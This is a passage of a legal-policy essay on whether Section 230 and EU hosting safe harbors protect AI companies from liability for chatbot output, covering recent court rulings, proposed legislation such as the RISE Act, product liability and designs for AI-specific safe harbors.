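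This argument is strongest when a user dictates the accusation and asks the chatbot to polish the grammar, and weak when the user asks an open question, because then the request does not contain the false claim. Between these cases, the law professor Eric Goldman has suggested that the law might treat model and user as "some kind of co-creators", according to Reason magazine. The provider would still not be immune, since the statute withholds immunity from anyone who is responsible even "in part", but co-creation could affect whether the provider is at fault. Miers told the magazine that it is hard to justify liability when a company has reasonable safeguards and the user deliberately gets around them.

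Henderson and colleagues conclude that Section 230 will probably not cover newly generated content, but they would rather have courts look at each design than adopt a blanket rule. They worry that the current test would recreate the Prodigy problem, because a company that hires contractors to write better training answers looks more like the author of the output, while one that quotes dreadful material verbatim may keep its immunity. They therefore propose reading Section 230(c)(2), the provision on voluntary moderation, to mean that good-faith efforts to remove false speech should not increase a company's liability.

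### What the courts have decided

As of December 2026, no US appeals court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's answers. In August, the law firm Crowell & Moring described Section 230's application to generative AI features as an issue of first impression.

The most direct ruling is *Bouck v. Meta*, in which investors had lost money on a Chinese penny stock after seeing scam ads on Facebook and Instagram. They alleged that the scammers had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that writes and illustrates variations of an ad. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reprints much of the decision of March 24, 2026. Judge Richard Seeborg relied partly on an experiment in which a Reuters journalist asked the tool for an ad about "making 10% weekly returns". The tool added lines, including a promise of "steady weekly income with our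 proven system". Seeborg wrote that such language "is still the creation of Meta", even if the scammers inspired it.

The ruling established only that the allegations, if true, would defeat the immunity. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, reports that Seeborg dismissed the case in June because, if Meta had helped write the false statements, the claim was one for securities fraud, which federal law barred the investors from bringing under state law. Goldman told American Banker's *Scam ads used a BofA exec. Now Meta faces the fallout* that he considers *Bouck* and a similar 2024 ruling, *Forrest v. Meta*, outliers.

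On the day of the first *Bouck* ruling, Seeborg held in *Suddeth v. Meta* that Section 230 did protect Meta against claims that its algorithms had amplified scam ads, because in that case the scammers had supplied the content. Under *Coyote System*, by contrast, the EU's top court treats some algorithmic ordering as control that forfeits the safe harbor. Not all American courts agree with *Suddeth*. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit denied immunity for an algorithm that recommended a dangerous "Blackout Challenge" video to a child.

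In the main defamation cases, AI companies have won or lost on grounds other than Section 230. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to embezzlement. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, OpenAI could have invoked Section 230 but chose to rely on ordinary defamation law. OpenAI won in May 2025. The Georgia court found that a reasonable reader in the circumstances would not have taken the output as fact, and that Walters had no evidence that OpenAI could have known it would probably be false. The Institute suggests that a company has little reason to risk an unfavorable ruling on its immunity when it can win without claiming immunity.

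Google has so far been less successful against Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who listed 22 false statements by its AI tools, including accusations of rape and invented criminal convictions. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) let the case proceed in July. Google disputed publication, malice and damages, and the court's opinion does not mention Section 230. Starbuck had written to Google's legal department twice before the statements on his list appeared, and Adams thought it possible that the responsible people knew of the falsehoods and did nothing. Notice can therefore matter even in the US, as evidence of fault, which helps a public figure such as Starbuck, who must prove that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Goldman's *Section 230 Preempts Predator Access Claims Against Apple, Snap, and Verizon* describes a 2025 case in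 which the same Delaware court applied Section 230, but a user had created all of the material in that case.

Suits over deaths have also mostly concerned questions other than Section 230. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of a teenager who died by suicide argued that the chatbot was a defective product. The company relied on the First Amendment and had not invoked Section 230, according to the website AI Standard of Care. A federal court in Florida let most of the claims proceed in May 2025 without ruling on the immunity. Brown Political Review's *Section 230 Is Not Fit for AI* suggested that *Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of another teenager filed that August, might bring the first significant ruling on AI platforms' liability for harm to users. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the attacker's plans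 and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

Other cases raise the question of authorship more directly. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over a false claim in an AI Overview that the state's attorney general was suing Wolf River. Three teenagers are suing xAI because Grok allegedly turned photos of them into sexual images. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, thinks their case could test the boundaries of Section 230. The photos came from outside xAI, but the alleged illegality lies in what Grok did to them, so the material contribution test seems to favor the teenagers.

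Appeals courts may take years to decide whether Section 230 protects AI companies. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit held in *California v. Meta* that a company cannot immediately appeal a ruling that denies it Section 230 protection. Cope (2026) objects in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that services will have to fight long and costly lawsuits before they can appeal. An AI company denied protection by a trial court in the Ninth Circuit will generally have to do the same, and many cases settle before an appeal.

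### The attempt to exclude AI by statute

Congress could settle whether Section 230 protects AI companies. In June 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have removed the immunity for claims over a service's use or provision of generative AI. Senator Ted Cruz objected and blocked the bill (Fortune, 2025), and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

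The bill's failure does not mean that AI companies have immunity. Its sponsors said they were clarifying the law, although Henderson and colleagues point out that the perceived need for a bill suggests some chance that courts would otherwise protect AI. The bill would also have removed immunity wherever a service uses generative AI, which might have changed the result in *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024). In that case, the AI had moderated users' posts but written none of them, and a federal court in California held that the platform kept its Section 230 protection.

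### User posts and generated text

Section 230 and the E-Commerce Directive differ sharply in how they treat user posts, but much less in how they treat AI-generated text. If a chatbot invents an accusation, probably neither law protects its provider, because both cover only information that someone else supplied.

The remaining difference is whose information the law covers, which could matter to deployers. EU hosting law covers only information provided by a recipient of the service, whereas Section 230 covers information from any other content provider. Henderson and colleagues think that a company hosting a chatbot built on other developers' models is probably immune in the US, even if the developers are not. A bank that puts another company's chatbot on its website could make the same argument in a US court if the chatbot defames Alder. The outcome would depend on whether the bank's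 own instructions and documents had contributed to the false claim.

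## What would safe harbors designed for AI look like, and would they work?

The EU's hosting exemption and Section 230 protect a company only for text that someone else supplied, so an AI company that wants protection for its model's answers probably needs a new law. Legal scholars in Europe have suggested ways to base one on the Digital Services Act, and a US senator has introduced a bill that takes a different approach. Others would treat AI as a product and make the companies behind it liable for its design.

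### Building on the Digital Services Act

The first proposals date from 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release, and were more about duties than protection. Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer wanted to extend notice and action to large generative models. Any user could report a harmful answer, but the company would give priority to reports from "trusted flaggers", who would register with the authorities and test the models for weaknesses. A flagger would submit the prompt and the answer. Engineers at the developer or deployer would then change the system or block its output so that the prompt no longer produced the problem, and would also check for easy workarounds. The proposal does not include an exemption from damages for companies that do all this.

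*Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) likewise argues that reducing the risks of language models will probably require trusted flaggers as well as automated detection. These flaggers would need funding, and the title of a 2026 study of flaggers already working under the DSA, *There is literally zero funding*, suggests that funding is lacking.

Botero Arcila (2023), in *Is it a Platform?*, looked to existing law instead. The DSA's definition of a search engine does not depend on the format of the results, so a language model that answers in prose may already qualify. The Commission's designation of ChatGPT supports this reading for its search function, but being classed as a search engine does little to protect a provider from lawsuits.

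In Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026), Marco Bassini and Andrea Palumbo propose a "stick-and-carrot" trade. AI providers would take on the DSA's duties to assess and reduce risks, and in return they would get the liability exemption that hosts have. They admit that it is disputable whether a model's output is third-party content, but they argue for the trade on practical grounds. The AI Act's risk rules for general-purpose models apply to the model, but some dangers depend on the application around it. A chatbot that might encourage self-harm, for example, also needs an interface that warns the user or ends the conversation. The exemption would make these duties easier to bear and spare providers strict liability for the output of a "black box".

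The EU has less reason to offer this trade now than when Bassini and Palumbo wrote. The designation already imposes the risk duties on ChatGPT's search function, so the EU would be granting an exemption in return for duties that largely apply already. Bassini and Palumbo also expect the arrangement to help smaller companies especially. But the DSA's systemic risk duties apply only to very large services, so a small company would get the exemption without most of the duties that are supposed to justify it.

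*Reconceptualizing Information Society Services (ISS) in the Era of Generative AI*, a law student's thesis (Ershad Tavanadoost, 2026), proposes a new legal class, the "Enhanced Generative Intermediary", for services that both give access to information and generate it. This would fill the gap in the DSA's list of services. Tavanadoost argues that courts cannot keep stretching categories that assume a passive provider, and that each company's duties should depend on its actual influence. However, the thesis doesn't set conditions for immunity, and it calls for official guidance or legislation to divide responsibility among providers, deployers and users.

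### The RISE Act

The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, is a bill that Cynthia Lummis, a US senator from Wyoming, introduced in June 2025. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) called it the first stand-alone bill to pair a conditional liability shield for AI developers with a transparency mandate. The bill would shield a developer from civil liability for its AI's errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the AI to serve a client.

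To qualify, the developer would have to publish a model card and a model specification before release. The model card describes the sources of the training data, the tests and the model's limitations. The specification includes the hidden instructions that shape the model's behavior. The developer could redact trade secrets only if they were unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. It would also have to tell professionals how the product is known to fail. It would have 30 days to update these disclosures after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new failure. If it missed that deadline, it would lose immunity only for later harm that the delay caused. The immunity would not cover recklessness or willful misconduct.

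Suppose a doctor follows an AI product's advice and prescribes ten times the right dose. Under Senator Lummis's bill, the patient could sue the doctor but not the developer, even if the developer had been careless. The senator's office stressed in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) that professionals would keep their duty to verify what the AI tells them. The doctor's insurer may therefore end up paying for the developer's mistake. The bill would not cover a chatbot that talks directly to the public.

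PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* lists no step after the bill's referral to the Senate Commerce Committee, and the bill will lapse in January 2027 if Congress has not passed it. Other recent proposals in Washington would instead place more responsibility on developers. Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that negotiators were discussing a duty of care that would require developers to design their products to prevent "catastrophic risks". According to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, a House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

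### AI as a product

A company's liability under a hosting safe harbor depends largely on what it does after learning of a problem, whereas product liability depends on whether the product was as safe as people are entitled to expect. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date.

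A person injured by a defective product does not have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. If the manufacturer refuses to obey a court order to disclose evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. The manufacturer also remains liable for defects that its own later updates introduce. When a defective model makes another company's product dangerous, the victim can sue the model's developer as the maker of a component.

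The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. Only individuals can claim, and they cannot claim for lost reputation or lost sales alone, so Alder Books, the fictional publisher, would get no compensation under it for a chatbot's false accusation.

It is unclear how far the directive covers bad advice, even when the advice causes physical injury. Its recitals exclude information from the definition of a product. In *Krone-Verlag* (2021), a case under the old directive, the Court of Justice held that a harmful health tip did not make a printed newspaper a defective product. A chatbot is both software and a source of information, so a court could treat a dangerous answer as either a malfunction or bad advice. Treating it as a malfunction seems better when the fault lies in how the company trained or tested the system,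 but the Court has not yet decided the question.

The Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have given victims who had to rely on national fault rules access to evidence about high-risk AI systems. It would also have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a provider's fault had caused the harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Tech Policy Press' *Why Europe Needs Conversational Liability for AI Harms* calls for reviving it, at least for chatbots, along with a binding duty to anticipate and prevent foreseeable harms.

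*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023), an early academic version of this approach, divides liability between developers and deployers. Its first example is software that reads license plates at a parking garage. The developer should be responsible for updating the software when a country changes its plates, and the garage's operator should guard against drivers with fake ones. A chatbot is different because it keeps changing, partly in response to its users. If someone manipulates it by feeding it biased data, the paper argues, the developer and deployer should be jointly liable.

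Kretschmer and colleagues also borrow from the safe harbors. They would give developers and deployers of such systems a joint duty to correct unlawful output "expeditiously", the word the E-Commerce Directive uses for hosts. A developer could escape liability only by disclosing enough about its inputs, such as training data, which is close to the bargain in the RISE Act.

Product liability and a safe harbor could therefore coexist. A legislature could make AI companies strictly liable for injuries and still exempt them from damages for defamation until they receive a notice. Whether that exemption would work depends on how well the Directive's conditions for hosts fit a company whose system writes the text.

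### Knowledge of an answer not yet written

A notice to a host identifies a particular item, usually by its web address. Alder can send a chatbot's provider the prompt, the answer and the date, but that answer has already reached its reader. Alder also wants to stop the next such answer, which a notice can't identify because the chatbot hasn't generated it yet.

A provider cannot know in advance what its model will write, but it can know that the model has made a particular false claim and may repeat it. The Munich court accepted that a false AI Overview can recur. A law for AI would therefore have to define knowledge as awareness of a specific tendency in the system. It would also have to drop the neutral-role test, because a company whose training shapes the answers would probably fail it from the start, especially after *Coyote System*.

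Notices would also be a less reliable source of knowledge. Alder can search a social network for its own name, but it cannot see what a chatbot tells other people in private. When a host deletes a post, the author can object, but nobody has the same interest in defending a chatbot's answer. A company could therefore use notices to suppress accurate criticism, and the provider would lose little by complying.

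One alternative is to judge the provider's whole system instead of its response to each notice. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (Abiri, 2025) argues that ideas for reforming social media liability are relevant to generative AI, and cites a proposal to protect platforms whose response to unlawful uses "in general was reasonable". A court could then examine how an AI company tests its models and handles complaints, without deciding what the company knew about a single answer. But Alder could lose its case because the company had treated most other victims well.

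### Removing a claim that the model can rephrase

*Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024) predicts that notice and takedown would suffer "transplant rejection" in generative AI. The procedure works in copyright law because the complaint concerns clearly identifiable material. But if a provider blocks its chatbot from writing "Alder Books tricks its customers into paid subscriptions", the chatbot can still write that Alder signs people up without asking them.

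A developer also cannot retrain its model after every complaint, as Kretschmer and colleagues point out. They expect faster, context-dependent fixes that require the developer and deployer to work together. The law professor Eugene Volokh has suggested "notice-and-blocking" for defamatory claims, which would put a filter between the model and the user. The filter would have to recognize the accusation when it is reworded, much as Facebook had to find posts with essentially the same message in *Glawischnig-Piesczek*. It would also have to let through an answer that reports Alder's denial, even though that answer may repeat the accusation almost word for word.

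A capable model can usually tell the difference, but no filter will catch every paraphrase. If the provider lost its exemption after a single recurrence, the safe harbor would offer very little protection. If any attempt at a fix were enough to keep the exemption, Alder would have no real remedy. The law could instead require the provider to ask the chatbot many differently worded questions about Alder before and after the fix, and to show that the claim has all but disappeared. This would not work for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can correct its own version but not the copies on other people's computers.

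### Nobody else to sue

Suppose Alder loses a €50,000 contract on Monday because a customer read the false claim. Alder sends a notice on Tuesday, and the company that receives it fixes the problem on Wednesday. If a user posted the claim on a social network, the network could be exempt, but Alder could still sue the user for the €50,000. The same exemption for a company whose chatbot invented the claim would leave Alder with no one to sue.

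A hosting exemption leaves the user who posted the content liable, while an exemption for AI would leave the victim with the loss. The contrast is less sharp in practice, because many users are anonymous or have no money. The fairest version of an AI exemption might cover only claims for harm that the provider could not have prevented with reasonable care, but a defendant in a negligence case can already make that argument.

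AI companies have tried to use contracts to treat users as if they had written the outputs. Edwards, Szpotakowski and colleagues (2025), in *Private ordering, generative AI and the 'platformisation paradigm'*, studied the terms of 13 generative AI services in early 2023. Ten made the user responsible if an output infringed copyright, and the researchers found that providers were presenting themselves as neutral intermediaries. These terms may let a provider recover money from its user, but they do not bind Alder, and a user who asked an innocent question did not write the accusation. Kretschmer and colleagues want the law to stop developers from using contracts to pass their duty of correction to deployers or users.

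### Output filters and the monitoring ban

The DSA's ban on general monitoring probably leaves states free to require output filters. If a new law extended the ban to AI output, the ban's effect would depend on what a state wanted the filter to find.

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 million answers a day, almost all of them lawful. If a state orders its provider to block everything illegal, and the filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of the lawful answers, it blocks about 100,000 lawful answers a day. If the chatbot also produces 1,000 illegal answers a day and the filter catches them all, it still blocks 100 lawful answers for each illegal one. Suppose a court instead orders the provider to block only the false claim about Alder, and 2,000 lawful answers a day mention Alder. A filter with a 1% error rate, ten times as high, would wrongly block only 20 of them. The software might have to scan all 100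 million answers for Alder's name, but under *Glawischnig-Piesczek* this would still count as specific monitoring.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) notes that the DSA already requires intermediaries to publish the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. An error rate of 0.1% would look excellent in such a report, so the number of blocked answers matters too. Providers may also set their filters to block too much. Tushnet (2023), in *27th Annual BTLJ-BCLT Symposium*, records a similar criticism of the EU's copyright rules. A speaker called it unrealistic for the Court of Justice to expect upload filters to distinguish lawful from unlawful content, because companies have more reason to overblock than to protect free expression.

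A complete ban could stop a state from requiring filters against instructions for biological weapons, since such a filter must assess the meaning of every answer instead of looking for one defined claim. A narrower ban could forbid orders to find everything illegal but allow orders to filter for a few listed dangers, with limits on how many lawful answers a filter may block.

### A three-tier scheme

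A legislature could also imitate the directive's three categories by giving separate exemptions to suppliers of computing power or network access, to model providers and to deployers.

| Test | Compute or network supplier | Model provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Usually doesn't see the answers | Can learn of the model's tendencies, but may not see a deployer's conversations | Can see its own chatbot's conversations, but knows little about the training |
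| Removal | Can only cut off the customer | Can correct or filter the model, except for copies that others have downloaded | Can change its instructions and documents, add a filter or switch the chatbot off |
| Someone else to sue | The model provider and the deployer | The deployer, unless it is exempt too | The model provider, unless it is exempt too |
| Ban on general monitoring | Fits well | Protects lawful answers, but could block useful safety rules | Same as for the model provider |

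The scheme fits the supplier. A company that only rents out servers has about as little to do with a model's answers as an access provider has with its subscribers' emails, and the existing safe harbors may already cover it. The scheme no longer fits when a cloud company runs a model itself and sells the answers, or when one company occupies all three tiers, as Google does with AI Overviews. The exemptions would therefore have to depend on what a company did in each case.

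The scheme fails when both the model provider and the deployer are exempt. Suppose a bank's chatbot calls Alder a fraud. The error may come from the model or from a document that the bank uploaded, and Alder cannot tell which. If each company can blame the other and claim its own exemption, Alder gets no compensation. Joint liability would let Alder sue either company and leave them to divide the damages between themselves.

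A legislature could still protect a deployer that acts promptly on notices, as long as the model provider remains liable. For open models, it makes more sense to protect the developer and hold the deployer liable, because the developer may have no contact with the deployer and no way to correct its copy. Kretschmer and colleagues would place liability first on the deployer that adapts an open model for its own purposes.

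### When an AI system acts

The safe harbors concern information, but AI agents also carry out tasks. If a bookseller's AI agent orders 500 copies of a book from Alder when the bookseller wanted five, there is no illegal content to remove, and a notice cannot undo the order. Whether the bookseller must pay depends on contract law and on how much authority it gave the agent. The new Product Liability Directive does not cover purely financial losses like this one. The RISE Act would reach further than the safe harbors because its definition of an error includes an AI product's "action" as well as its output, but only when a licensed professional is using the product for a client.
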